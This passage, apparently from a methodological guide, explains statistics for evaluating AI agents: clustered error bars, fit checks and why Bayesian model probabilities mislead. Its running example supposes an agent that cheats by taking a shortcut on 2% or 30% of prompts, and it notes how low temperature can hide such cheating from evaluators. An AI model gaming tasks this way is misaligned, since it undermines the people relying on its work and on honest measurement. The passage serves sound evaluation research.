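An evaluator who wants a narrower interval can run the agent more often on the same prompts or write new ones. With 1,000 runs on each of the 100 prompts, the constant-rate model would give a standard error of 0.12 points. The correct standard error would be 1.40 points, because repeating the same prompts doesn't reduce the variance between prompts. One run on each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts would lower it to 1.16 points with a hundredth of the runs.

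How much repetition helps depends on the benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated ρ for repeated runs of a code benchmark at 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the AI system. At 0.95, even unlimited repetition can remove only 5% of the variance of a single run per task. Repetition can help more in the shortcut example, where up to 85% of the single-run variance comes from randomness within prompts.

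Miller warns against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random an AI system's output is) to make results look more stable. Suppose that the system's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature it always gives the more likely answer, so every score becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can also shift. If taking the shortcut were a single choice of word, an agent that took it 2% or 30% of the time would never take it at zero temperature. The evaluator would then report a rate of zero for an agent that cheats in 16% of normal runs.

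Precision is easier to gain when comparing two AI systems. If both attempt the same prompts, the evaluator can take the difference on each prompt and calculate the standard error from those differences. For two agents with the same pattern of 2% and 30% rates, this gives a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 if she treats the two tests as unrelated. Miller calls this reduction "free", reasonably assuming that systems tend to find the same questions hard. The interval doesn't narrow if the two agents have opposite patterns. The correct standard error is then 3.2 points, and treating the tests as unrelated would make the comparison look more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, includes a reanalysis of one public comparison. After correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

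### Small samples and few clusters

All of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how many results are enough. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for AI systems with known success rates, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When the questions came in clusters, the clustered intervals also failed in small samples.

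The usual formula for the standard error fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If an agent takes no shortcuts in 20 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, and so is the width of the interval. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 0 out of 20, both have an upper limit of about 16%, which is a much more sensible figure to give someone deciding whether to deploy the agent. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes, though they also tried other distributions.

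Neither alternative corrects a wrong model. The Wilson interval for the 1,000 pooled runs is 13.9% to 18.4%, about as narrow as the original, because it also assumes a constant rate. The evaluator has to account for the clusters separately.

That is difficult with few clusters, because the correction estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves. *GYROval* cites a common threshold of about 50. The running example has 100 prompts and is fairly safe, but many benchmarks draw on far fewer sources. Qiu demonstrated this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of the same school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers in templates. Each simulated test had 100 problems and used the same small AI system:

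| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

Here "coverage" is the share of intervals that contain the score on the full pool of problems. The true spread more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while the ordinary interval stays about 13.5 points wide. Resampling whole templates, which has much the same effect as using clustered standard errors, improves coverage a lot, but not enough when there are only ten templates. In the most extreme case Qiu tried, 40 software tasks from a single repository, resampling repositories gave a coverage of zero because every resample contained the same repository.

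Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot on different questions or the published results of earlier AI systems, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% for average success rates on the concentrated tests. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage reached only 76% on the ten-template tests, so the correction may not work for every kind of score.

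### What a corrected interval leaves out

The corrected interval, from 12.5% to 19.5%, is valid for the best-fitting rate in the population from which the evaluator drew her prompts. It excludes both 4.8% and 27.2%, the true rates for the two deployments with uneven mixes. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would shrink to 0.18 points, and the interval would exclude both rates by a wider margin. Estimating the rate for either deployment would still require reweighting the prompts.

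The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from her other choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation across items, prompt wordings and repeated runs, which averaging reduces, from the effects of fixed choices such as the temperature and the scoring method. An evaluator who scores all 1,000 runs with one method cannot tell from them how another would have changed the result. The effect of the scaffold, the software through which an AI system acts as an agent, may also differ between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes a separate term for this in a model fitted to 29,923 results from 54 AI systems and 13 scaffolds. Error bars from a single scaffold leave such differences out. The practical solution is to repeat the test under a few different choices and report how much the result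 changes.

### When a wrong model gives the right answer

The constant-rate model, though false, gets the average right when the test mix matches the target population. This is an example of a general result. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984) proved in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* that fitting a wrong distribution still recovers the correct mean in large samples if and only if the distribution belongs to a linear exponential family. These families include the normal with a fixed variance, the Poisson and the simple success-or-failure model. With any of these, the best-fitting model has a predicted mean equal to the observed mean, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

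A wrong variance is therefore often harmless to the estimate itself. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give an example where the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but the analyst fits a normal model with a different fixed variance. The best-fitting mean is 0 whatever variance the analyst assumes. The error bars will be wrong, but the sandwich formula can correct them.

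Other distributions don't have this property. Suppose that an agent takes 1 minute in 60% of its runs and 11 minutes in the rest, an average of 5 minutes. The estimate from a normal model converges to 5 minutes. An analyst might instead choose a Laplace model, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, to limit the influence of outliers. Its estimate converges to the median, which is 1 minute. Someone who uses that figure to budget for the agent's computing costs will run out of money early. The sandwich formula doesn't correct this, because it gives an accurate error bar around the 1-minute estimate.

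Even a correct mean is enough only for questions about the mean. Suppose a user runs the same prompt twice, and the evaluator wants to know how often the agent will take the shortcut both times. Her model gives 0.16², or 2.6%. On an even mix of prompts, the true figure is the average of 0.02² and 0.30², or 4.5%.

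## Checking whether a model fits the behaviour at all

Evaluators who fit several models usually keep the best one, which may still describe the behaviour poorly. In the running example, a constant rate of 16% beats a constant rate of 10% by a likelihood ratio of about 30 million, but neither can account for a record in which many prompts have no shortcuts and several have five or more. The likelihood ratio measures how well a model fits the data compared with another model (relative fit), not how well it reproduces the data (absolute fit).

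In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) argue that cognitive scientists have put much more effort into comparing models than into falsifying them. They recommend simulating data from each fitted model and comparing it with the real data, and they call a model's success at this its generative performance. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) likewise include a validation step, where the modeller asks whether the model can account for the data at all.

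Several checks of absolute fit require different kinds of data and detect different faults, so it makes sense to begin with those that require the least data.

### Residuals against task features

A residual is the observed result minus the model's prediction. If the model is right, residuals should average about zero for any group of tasks the evaluator picks in advance, such as long tasks or tasks that use a web browser.

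Suppose that 50 of the evaluator's 100 prompts mention a deadline, and that 40 of those 50 are of the high-rate kind. The agent takes the shortcut in about 24.4% of runs with a deadline and 7.6% of runs without one. The constant-rate model predicts 16% for both, so the average residuals are +8.4 and −8.4 percentage points. With enough prompts, the evaluator could find this pattern even with one run per prompt.

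The choice of feature to check matters a great deal. One of Wilson and Collins's examples is a game with two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. In one of their models, the player chooses at random with a fixed bias. In another, the player repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that didn't, apart from occasional random choices. A player who follows the second rule without error chooses the better machine 80% of the time and switches machines on 32% of turns, and so does a random player with an 80% bias towards that machine. The two sequences of choices have the same distribution, so no check on the choices alone can separate the players. Sorting the choices by whether the previous one paid does separate them, because after a loss on the better machine the rule-follower always switches and the random player switches 20% of the time.

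The method only works for features that someone has recorded. It also produces false alarms if the evaluator tries many features, since about one in twenty will look significant at the 5% level by chance. A pattern found this way needs confirming on new prompts. Task length is the obvious feature to check first for estimates that depend on it, such as time horizons.

### Simulating the test from the fitted model

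In a **posterior predictive check**, the evaluator uses the fitted model to generate imitation records and asks whether the real one would look out of place among them:

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior, here a rate close to 16%.
2. Simulate the whole test with it, using the same number of prompts and runs.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated record, such as the number of prompts with no shortcuts.
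4. Repeat this many times, and see where the summary of the real record falls.

A **parametric bootstrap** is similar but simulates every record from the single best estimate. For the running example, the expected numbers can be calculated without simulation:

| Shortcuts in ten runs | Prompts expected at a constant 16% | Prompts expected in truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 42.3 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 14.4 |
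| 2 | 28.6 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| 5 or more | 1.3 | 7.5 |

If the evaluator summarises each record by its number of prompts with no shortcuts, the simulated values vary around 17.5 with a standard deviation of just under 4. The real record has 42 such prompts, far more than the model predicts. But if she uses the total number of shortcuts, the simulated totals centre on the real total of 160 and the model passes. It would pass whatever the agent did, because she chose the rate to match the total. The check is therefore useful only with a summary that the fitting didn't force to match. Even then it is somewhat lenient, because the same data are used to fit the model and to test it.

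Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) applied the bootstrap version to real AI systems in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for tasks that a system passes about half the time and places them on a common scale of difficulty. They built the scale by running each of nine AI systems 40 times on each task, in four areas: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user's mistake. They fitted a Rasch model, the item response model with every task's discrimination set to 1.

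Wang and colleagues removed one system at a time, refitted the Rasch model and measured how far the task difficulties moved. The median shift was between 0.08 and 0.12 units of ability, depending on the area. In data simulated from the fitted model it was about 0.03, so the real difficulties moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as they would if the model were correct. They conclude that the behaviour departs from the Rasch model, though the check doesn't identify the cause.

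A shift of 0.12 changes a success probability near 50% by about 3 percentage points. The difficulty ranking of the tasks hardly changed (the lowest rank correlation was 0.978), and no system's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082. But the estimated difficulty of a few tasks moved by more than 10 units. The evidence therefore supports using the scale to rank tasks and place systems, at least when one of these nine systems is left out, but gives little support for relying on the exact difficulty of a particular task.

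### Overdispersion across repeated runs

Overdispersion is more variation in repeated results than the fitted model allows. With n runs per prompt and a constant rate r, the count of shortcuts per prompt has variance

n · r · (1 − r) = 10 × 0.16 × 0.84 = 1.34

Adding the parts within and between prompts, as for the error bar, gives the true variance:

(0.196 + 2.10) / 2 + 1.4² = 3.11

The ratio of the two is 2.31, which is also the design effect that widened the evaluator's error bar. If the agent had a constant rate, the ratio would typically differ from 1 by about 0.13 through chance, so the observed value is nearly ten standard deviations too high. The evaluator can calculate the ratio from the counts in a minute, without knowing how the prompts differ.

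The check does not show why the counts vary too much. An agent that cheats at a constant rate would produce similar excess variation if a tool failed during all ten runs on some prompts, leaving no opportunity to cheat. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to tell these explanations apart.

She also needs to run the agent more than once on each prompt. Suppose she draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs the agent once on each. Each run then has a 16% chance of ending in a shortcut, independently of the others. An agent with the same 16% rate on every prompt would produce any given set of outcomes with the same probability, so she cannot tell from the outcomes alone that there are two kinds of prompt, however many prompts she adds.

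Wang and colleagues encountered the same problem in real data. A common diagnostic for Rasch models is the squared residual divided by the model's predicted variance, which should average about 1. By convention, a value between 0.5 and 1.5 is acceptable for a task. On the instruction-following tasks, the average was about 1.01 when they treated the runs as independent, which looks like a nearly perfect fit. Yet this was one of the areas where task difficulties shifted much more than the model allowed.

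To explain the discrepancy, they give an approximate formula. If the true success probability p differs from the prediction by δ, the expected squared residual is roughly

- single runs: 1 + δ² / (p(1 − p))
- n runs taken together: 1 + n · δ² / (p(1 − p))

In their example, an error of 0.3 at p = 0.5 gives a fit statistic of 1.36 when runs are checked one at a time, which is within the acceptable range, but about 15 when 40 runs are checked together.

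The first figure is wrong if 0.5 is the predicted probability. For a single run with predicted probability q, the diagnostic equals (1 − q)/q after a success and q/(1 − q) after a failure. When q is 0.5, both are exactly 1. The average is then 1 whether the system truly succeeds half the time, always or never. The formula for single runs would hold if the evaluator divided by the true variance, but she doesn't know it, and Wang and colleagues' own definition uses the predicted one. With that definition, the exact expected value is

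1 + δ(1 − 2q) / (q(1 − q))

The error now enters as δ instead of δ², so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the running example, the single-run diagnostic averages 0.29 on the low-rate prompts and 1.71 on the high-rate prompts, so its overall average is exactly 1.

This correction strengthens Wang and colleagues' case for repeated runs, because single runs are even less informative than they thought, particularly for a method that seeks out tasks with success rates near 50%. Their figure for 40 runs still holds, since the exact value is 15.04 with a prediction of 50% and a true rate of 80%. The correction also means that the single-run diagnostic in their quality checks, where every task in three of the four areas fell within the acceptable range, deserves little weight.

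### Dependence between tasks

Item response models assume local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are given, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. Two questions about the same passage may violate this, because a system that misreads the passage will probably get both wrong.

**Yen's Q3** tests local independence for each pair of tasks. The evaluator fits the model, calculates every system's residual on each task, and correlates the two sets of residuals across systems. If local independence holds, the correlation should be close to zero. The adjusted version subtracts the average correlation over all pairs, and researchers often treat values above 0.2 or 0.3 as signs of dependence.

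Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated Q3 for five language-model benchmarks, after fitting an item response model with an extra parameter for lucky guesses to between 3,467 and 4,680 AI systems:

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile, adjusted | Pairs above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% |
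| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and that the exceptions probably come from shared templates or topics. That seems right for most pairs of questions. However, they had already removed questions that correlated weakly with the total score, so their figures describe only the questions that remained.

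Small correlations can also add up. By the design-effect formula, an average residual correlation of 0.004 across all pairs of 5,600 equally variable questions would multiply the variance of a system's average residual by about 23. An evaluator who assumed local independence would then make the error bar for the total score nearly five times too narrow. A mean residual correlation close to zero is therefore less reassuring for a long benchmark than for a short one.

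Q3 is reliable only with many AI systems. With nine, as in Wang and colleagues' panel, unrelated residuals would often correlate at 0.35 or more in either direction by chance. The running example has only one system, which is too few to calculate Q3 at all.

Li and colleagues also report M2, a statistic that compares the observed success rates for single questions and pairs of questions with those the model implies. They convert it into an error measure called RMSEA. By convention, values below 0.05 are good and values above 0.10 are poor. Their own fits had values between 0.044 and 0.069. For TinyBenchmarks, an earlier item response calibration, they obtained values from 364 to 647. Numbers that large look more like a failed calculation than a measurement of poor fit, and Li and colleagues note that the calibration used only 395 systems to estimate up to 15 abilities. Wang and colleagues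 point out that M2 also reduces repeated runs to a single pass or fail, so it can miss the overdispersion that repeated runs would reveal.

A simpler check uses the raw correlations. If success on every task becomes more likely as a single ability rises, and local independence holds, no two tasks can be negatively correlated across systems, apart from sampling error. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this to find faulty questions. They flagged questions whose correlations with other questions or with the total score were unusually low or negative, and had experts inspect them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws, such as a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or faulty grading. None of their statistics found every known faulty question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Truong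 and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations may instead mean that the model is wrong, because sound questions can draw on different abilities.

### Information-matrix tests

White also proposed a test based on the two quantities in the sandwich formula, V (the curvature) and J (the variation in slope), which are equal when the model is correct. If estimates of the two differ by more than chance would explain, the model is misspecified. The test doesn't require specifying in advance how the model might be wrong.

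In the running example, the test amounts to the overdispersion check if the evaluator treats each prompt with its ten runs as one unit. If she treats each run as a separate unit, J equals V at the fitted rate whatever the system's true behaviour, so the constant-rate model always passes the test.

Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, developed two versions of the information matrix test for models that infer which skills a student has mastered. To measure the tests' power, they fitted a model with five skills to the answers of 536 school students on 15 fraction problems. They treated this fitted model as the truth and used it to generate 500 pairs of data sets, with 134 simulated students in each data set. They then fitted the correct model to one member of each pair and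 a model with some skills deleted to the other, and checked how well the tests told the two fits apart.

| Skills deleted from the model | Area under the curve, first test | Area under the curve, second test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a test gives stronger evidence of misspecification for a randomly chosen wrong fit than for a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing. Both tests almost always detected the loss of skills 2 and 4, which matter for the hardest problems. They did little better than guessing when the missing skill was skill 5, which only two problems require. Deleting three skills was harder to detect than deleting two, so the number of wrong assumptions is a poor guide to whether a test will detect them.

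These results come from simulated students and a type of model that evaluators seldom use for AI systems. They show that the tests can work with modest samples, but not how often the tests would catch the faults common in AI evaluations.

### Simulation and recovery

The checks so far examine a fitted model. Before running a planned test, an evaluator can also check whether it could distinguish her candidate models. She simulates data from each candidate, fits all of them to each simulated data set, and tabulates which one her procedure chooses. Wilson and Collins call this step model recovery and place it before fitting the real data. Their preceding step, parameter recovery, checks whether fitting a model to its own simulated data returns the parameter values used in the simulation.

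Suppose the evaluator can afford 1,000 runs and has two candidates: a constant rate of 16%, and two equally common kinds of prompt with rates of 2% and 30%. She chooses the second if the variance ratio is higher than a constant rate would produce in 95% of tests. The table gives approximate results for three designs, together with the correct standard error of the average rate when the second candidate is true:

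| Design | Constant rate true and chosen | Two kinds true and chosen | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts × 1 run | 100% | 0% | 1.16 points |
| 500 prompts × 2 runs | 95% | about 90% | 1.24 points |
| 100 prompts × 10 runs | 95% | over 99% | 1.76 points |

With one run per prompt, the procedure always chooses the constant rate, so its perfect record in the first column is uninformative. Running each prompt twice seems the better default, because two runs on each of 500 prompts lose very little precision and usually reveal differences between prompts. An evaluator who wants only the most precise average should still run each prompt once, but cannot then use the outcomes to detect those differences.

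Good recovery in simulations is easy to over-interpret, because one of the candidates is true by construction (the M-closed case), whereas the real behaviour probably comes from something not on the list. Simulating from a few models outside the list is therefore also useful, because it shows which candidate the procedure chooses when all of them are wrong.

### What a pass or a failure means for the claim

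A model may pass a check only because the check had little power, as with the single-run diagnostic or the deleted fifth skill, yet people often misread a pass as evidence that the model is right. Before relying on a pass, the evaluator should simulate the fault that would damage her conclusion and see how often the check detects it.

The opposite mistake is to reject every model that fails a test. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari note that the power of their tests approaches 100% as the sample grows, provided that the fault affects the quantity being tested. Since practically every model of behaviour is wrong somewhere, almost any of them will fail given enough data. Suppose the agent's two rates were 15% and 17% instead of 2% and 30%. With 1,000 runs on each of 100 prompts, the variance ratio would be about 1.74, more than five standard deviations above what the model predicts. But allowing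 for the difference between the rates would only widen the standard error of the average from 0.12 to 0.15 percentage points, which would not change any decision about deploying the agent. The size of a misfit in the units of the conclusion, here percentage points, is therefore more useful than its statistical significance.

The evaluator should therefore check whether the model fits the feature of the behaviour that her claim uses. For example, suppose she responds to the overdispersion by fitting a Beta distribution of rates across prompts, the kind of smooth curve that Tironi and colleagues used, and matches it to the observed mean and variance. This model is also wrong, because there are only two rates.

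| Quantity | Constant rate | Beta curve | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortcut rate | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Shortcut in both of two runs on one prompt | 2.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Prompts with a rate above 20% | 0% | 31% | 50% |
| Prompts with a rate above 50% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The Beta curve gives the right answers to the first two questions, which depend only on the mean and variance. The overdispersion check is a suitable test for those claims, and the curve passes it. Passing does not show that the curve is right about the last two rows. If the evaluator compared the full distribution of counts with the curve's prediction, tests with 100 prompts would still miss the difference about a third of the time.

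If she claims there are no prompts on which the agent usually cheats, she needs to check the highest rates. The Beta curve predicts 0.7 prompts in 100 with eight or more shortcuts in ten runs, while the true expected number is 0.1, so she can hardly tell the two apart from her existing record. She would do better to run the agent another 50 times on each of the seven or eight prompts with five or more shortcuts. She should judge these prompts by the new runs alone, because she picked them for their high counts, and luck will have inflated some of those counts. If the agent cheats about 15 times in 50 on every one, the claim looks much safer for the prompts she tested, even though she still has no correct model of the agent.

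## Why posterior probabilities mislead when every candidate is wrong

Evaluators often use Bayes' rule to choose between candidate models of a system's behaviour. The rule gives each candidate a probability, and many readers take 99% to mean that the model is almost certainly right. This is reasonable in the M-closed setting, where one of the candidates is true. In the M-open setting, where none is, a model can reach 99% while describing the behaviour badly, even when another candidate is closer to the truth.

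### What the probabilities measure

To compare models with free parameters, a Bayesian averages each model's likelihood over its prior. This gives the marginal likelihood:

p(y | M) = ∫ m(y | θ) · p(θ | M) dθ

The **Bayes factor** is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

B₁₂ = p(y | M₁) / p(y | M₂)

Averaging the likelihood over the prior penalises a model that spreads its prior over values that fit poorly. Suppose the evaluator recorded 160 shortcuts in 1,000 runs and compares two models of them. One fixes the rate at 20%, and the other gives it a uniform prior from 0 to 100%. At 16%, its best-fitting rate, the flexible model makes the record almost 200 times as probable as the fixed model does. Most other rates fit far worse, so the Bayes factor in favour of the flexible model is only 5.7. Limiting its prior to rates below 50% would double this to 11.4, and more data would not remove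 that dependence on the prior.

The **posterior probability** of a model also takes account of its prior probability:

P(M_k | y) = P(M_k) · p(y | M_k) / Σ_j P(M_j) · p(y | M_j)

The denominator sums over the candidates only, so their probabilities add up to one even if all of them are false. Suppose the evaluator's only candidates are constant rates of 10% and 20%, with equal prior probabilities. The record favours 20% by a factor of about 157,000, which gives that model a probability of 99.9994%. If she adds a constant rate of 16% to the list, the probability of the 20% model drops to 0.5% without any new data. The agent has no constant rate, so all three models are false. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) point out in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* that a model may get a high probability simply because the alternatives are worse.

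There is a justification for Bayes' rule that doesn't require a true model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews work that derives the posterior as the distribution q that minimises

E_q[−log m(y | θ)] + KL(q, prior)

The first term is the average log loss on the data, and the second is the distance from the prior. Someone who accepts this trade-off can use the posterior even when every candidate is false. But its probabilities then only summarise how well the candidates have accounted for the data so far. They don't give the chance that a candidate is true or closest to the truth.

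### Which candidate wins with unlimited data

In the M-closed setting, Bayesian comparison is consistent, meaning that the probability of the true model approaches one as the data grow. If several candidates contain the truth, the one with the fewest parameters wins. In the M-open setting, by a result that goes back to Berk's 1966 article, the probability normally concentrates on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Write D₁ and D₂ for the divergences of two candidates, each at its best-fitting parameter value. For large n,

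expected log odds of model 1 over model 2 ≈ n · (D₂ − D₁)

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) lists both results among the attractions of the method. But the M-open result is less useful than it looks, because the nearest candidate may still be far from the truth and may be much more complicated than a rival that is nearly as good.

Choi and colleagues use the speeds of 4,215 galaxies to demonstrate the second problem. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to subsets of between 40 and 4,000 galaxies. As the subsets grew, posterior probability shifted towards mixtures with more curves, because the true distribution is not a mixture of a few bell curves and each extra curve brought the fit slightly closer to it. An evaluator who uses a similar model to count the "kinds of prompt" in a test should expect the number to rise as she adds prompts,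 unless the agent's rates take only a few values.

### Two wrong theories of an agent's choices

Yang and Zhu use a coin to show how posterior probabilities behave when the amount of data is finite. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that repeatedly chooses between a quick route and a careful one. Suppose the agent takes the quick route with a probability of 50%, independently each time. One theory puts this probability at 40% and another at 60%, so they are equally wrong, and the evaluator gives them equal prior probabilities.

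Neither theory has a free parameter, so the Bayes factor is just the likelihood ratio. If the agent takes the quick route x times in n trials,

log odds of the 60% theory = (2x − n) · log(0.6 / 0.4)

Every quick choice adds 0.405 to the log odds and every careful choice subtracts 0.405. Because the two are equally likely, the log odds follow a random walk with no drift, and their standard deviation after n trials is 0.405 · √n. At 1,000 trials this is 12.8. But 12 more choices of one kind than the other are enough to give one candidate a probability of 99%, which corresponds to log odds of 4.6.

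With 506 quick choices in 1,000, the 60% theory has a posterior probability of 99.2%, even though it predicts about 600 and 506 is six standard deviations below that. A posterior predictive check would reject both theories.

| Trials | Data sets in which one theory gets over 99% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The posterior favours each theory in half of these lopsided data sets. Unequal prior probabilities would make little difference, because they only move the starting point of the walk. Prior odds of ten to one move it by about six choices, while the lead after 1,000 trials has a standard deviation of 32 choices.

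Exact ties are rare in practice, so Yang and Zhu also replace the 40% theory with one of 42%, which is slightly less wrong than the 60% theory. A quick choice adds 0.357 to the log odds of the 60% theory and a careful choice subtracts 0.372. The average change per trial is −0.0074, in favour of the 42% theory, but the standard deviation per trial is 0.364. Over n trials, this average drift grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n, so the log odds eventually favour the better theory. The drift takes about 2,400 trials to match one standard deviation of the noise.

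At 1,000 trials, the worse theory gets a posterior probability over 99% in 14.8% of data sets, and the better theory does so in about 59%. So when either theory passes 99%, it is the worse one about one time in five. The risk that the worse theory passes 99% rises until around 600 trials and then falls. Yang and Zhu calculate that it is above 1% from 36 to 11,611 trials.

They found the same pattern when reconstructing evolutionary trees from genetic sequences, the problem that motivated their work. In one simulation, they compared the true tree with two wrong ones, using a false assumption about how mutation rates vary along the sequence. A wrong tree got a probability of over 99% in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% of those with 10,000.

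### Three kinds of limiting behaviour

Yang and Zhu classify how posterior probabilities can behave in large data sets when two models are equally right or equally wrong. They call the three types of behaviour good, bad and ugly.

In the good case, the probability settles on one sensible value because the models are identical, or because they overlap and the best-fitting value lies in the overlap. Suppose one theory allows any rate of quick choices between 40% and 60%, another allows any rate, and the true rate is 50%. With uniform priors, the probability of the narrower theory approaches 5/6, because its prior is five times as dense around 50%. Models like these seldom represent opposing scientific hypotheses.

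In the bad case, the probability keeps varying from one data set to the next, however large the data sets are. Suppose the two theories are that a rate is below 50% and that it is above 50%, and the true rate is exactly 50%. Both theories fit best at the boundary, where they make the same predictions. With enough data, the probability of either theory is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Yang and Zhu consider this less serious than it sounds, because an analyst who looks at the estimates will see that the rate is very close to 50% under both theories.

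The problem gets worse if the model understates the noise. Suppose the agent's average rate is exactly 16%, and the evaluator in the running example asks whether it is above or below 16%. If her error bar were correct, she would find a probability of over 99% for one side or the other in 2% of tests. The constant-rate model makes her error bar too narrow by a factor of 1.52, so she would find a probability that high in nearly 13% of tests.

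In the ugly case, the probability goes to 0 in half of the data sets and to 1 in the other half, as with the 40% and 60% theories. This happens when the models are equally wrong and also distinct, meaning they make different predictions even at their best-fitting values. It can happen even when the models have free parameters. Yang and Zhu also compare two normal models that estimate the mean, but one assumes too high a variance and the other too low. When they made the high-variance model slightly less wrong, the low-variance model still got a probability over 99% in 5% of data sets of 100 observations. They argue that the ugly case is probably the most relevant to real data analysis, since all models are simplifications and competing hypotheses usually make different predictions.

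Yang and Zhu argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method of inference. They acknowledge the opposing view that Bayes' rule works correctly and the analyst made the mistake by leaving the true model off the list. That view is also of little help to an evaluator who has no true model to add.

### What makes a Bayes factor unstable

Oelrich and colleagues worked out how much the log Bayes factor varies between data sets when two linear regression models compete. In the simplest version, both models assume the same known amount of noise. The variance is then the sum of two parts. One depends on how far apart the models' best predictions are, and the other on how much flexibility the models have that they don't share. Both parts increase if the true noise is greater than the assumed noise:

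Var(log B₁₂) = (σ*² / σ²) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / σ² + ½ · (σ*² / σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here σ*² is the true noise variance and σ² is the assumed one. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are each model's best approximation to the true averages. The matrices H₁ and H₂ turn the observed data into each model's predictions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose two models predict how long an agent takes on each of 100 tasks. Their best predictions differ on every task by half the assumed standard deviation of the noise, and each model has three parameters that the other lacks. If the priors are weak and the assumed noise variance is correct, the log Bayes factor has a variance of 25 + 3 = 28, so a shift of one standard deviation multiplies the Bayes factor by about 200. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, the variance of the log Bayes factor is 50 + 12 = 62 and the same shift multiplies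 the Bayes factor by about 2,600.

Overconfidence is therefore likely when the candidates give very different accounts of the behaviour, when they are flexible in different ways, and when they assume too little noise. The choice between routes illustrates the first condition. Theories of 42% and 60% have the same average drift as theories of 40% and 42%, because 40% and 60% are equally far from the truth. But the standard deviation per trial is 0.364 for the first pair and only 0.041 for the second. With 1,000 trials, the 40% theory almost never beats the 42% theory, which is closer to the truth.

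This is awkward for evaluators, who often want to compare a few sharply different explanations. Oelrich and colleagues accept the advice to capture uncertainty by covering the extremes of the possible models, but only if the analyst can also fill in the space between them. Probabilities for a small set of widely separated models are likely to be overconfident.

Oelrich and colleagues take their main example from macroeconomics. In 2007, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published an influential model of seven economic time series and compared it with eight variants, each with some of the parameters fixed. One variant had a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues drew 1,000 resamples of the data, in blocks to preserve the dependence over time, and recalculated the probabilities for each. In 35% of the resamples, a single model got over 99%, but it was not always the same model, and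 five different ones did so at least once. They also remark that Smets and Wouters continued to use the original model despite the variant's 99% probability.

The nine models look similar, so it isn't obvious why their results are so unstable. Oelrich and colleagues extended their formula to several outcomes and found that small differences between models can matter a lot if they concern combinations of outcomes whose noise the models underestimate. They proved their results only for linear regression and leave open whether the same causes operate in more general models.

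### When the nearest candidate doesn't win

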